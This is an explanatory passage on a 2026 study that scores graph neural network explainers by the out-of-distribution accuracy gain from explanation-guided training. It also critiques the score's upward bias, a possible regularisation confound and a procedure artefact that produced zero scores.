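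Another approach uses an explainer, a method that marks the nodes or links behind a prediction, to find which part of the graph a model relies on. If a model fails under a shift because it relies on irrelevant nodes, directing it to the relevant ones should improve its OOD accuracy. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) use this idea to score explainers.

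They train a network with a penalty that makes its output less sensitive to the nodes an explainer marked as irrelevant, then compare it with an ordinary network:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{guided OOD accuracy} - \text{ordinary OOD accuracy}}{\text{ordinary OOD accuracy}} \times 100\%$$

For example, raising OOD accuracy from 70% to 73.5% gives a score of 5%. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, so a model cannot gain just by favouring the more common classes in the test set.

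Zhang and colleagues used two collections of generated graphs, where the label depends on the presence of a triangle or a pentagon, and two collections of molecules. They divided each collection into quarters by properties such as the number of motifs or molecular weight. They trained on each quarter in turn and tested on the other three, so the splits include shifts to both higher and lower values of each property. They trained 11,200 models in total.

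They first tested the idea with correct explanations, taken from the generator for the artificial graphs and from experts for the molecules. With a graph attention network, the score was positive in all 32 published combinations of dataset, property and training quarter. It ranged from 0.01% to 10.6% and averaged 3.8%.

These figures are probably too high, because each is the largest gain across the three test quarters. If guidance had no effect and the three results varied independently around zero, the largest would still be positive seven times out of eight. The benefit also depended on the architecture. On one of the molecule collections, guidance lowered GIN's accuracy after training on either of the two heaviest quarters.

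In the two comparisons that Zhang and colleagues highlight, correct explanations did better than those from eight automatic explainers. On molecules that may cause mutations, most explainers gave positive but much smaller scores, and one lowered accuracy after training on the lightest or heaviest quarter of the molecules. On the triangle graphs, many explainers scored zero. The procedure had reduced their explanations to a chain of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs, so the procedure marked every node as relevant and had nothing left to penalise. The zeros are therefore due as much to the procedure as to the explainers.

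A positive score is some evidence that the ordinary model was using the wrong part of the graph, but it does not show how much of the accuracy drop this caused. The penalty could also help by limiting overfitting in general, which could be tested by guiding the model towards randomly chosen nodes instead. The score also uses only OOD accuracy, so guidance that raised ID and OOD accuracy equally would score well without reducing the drop.
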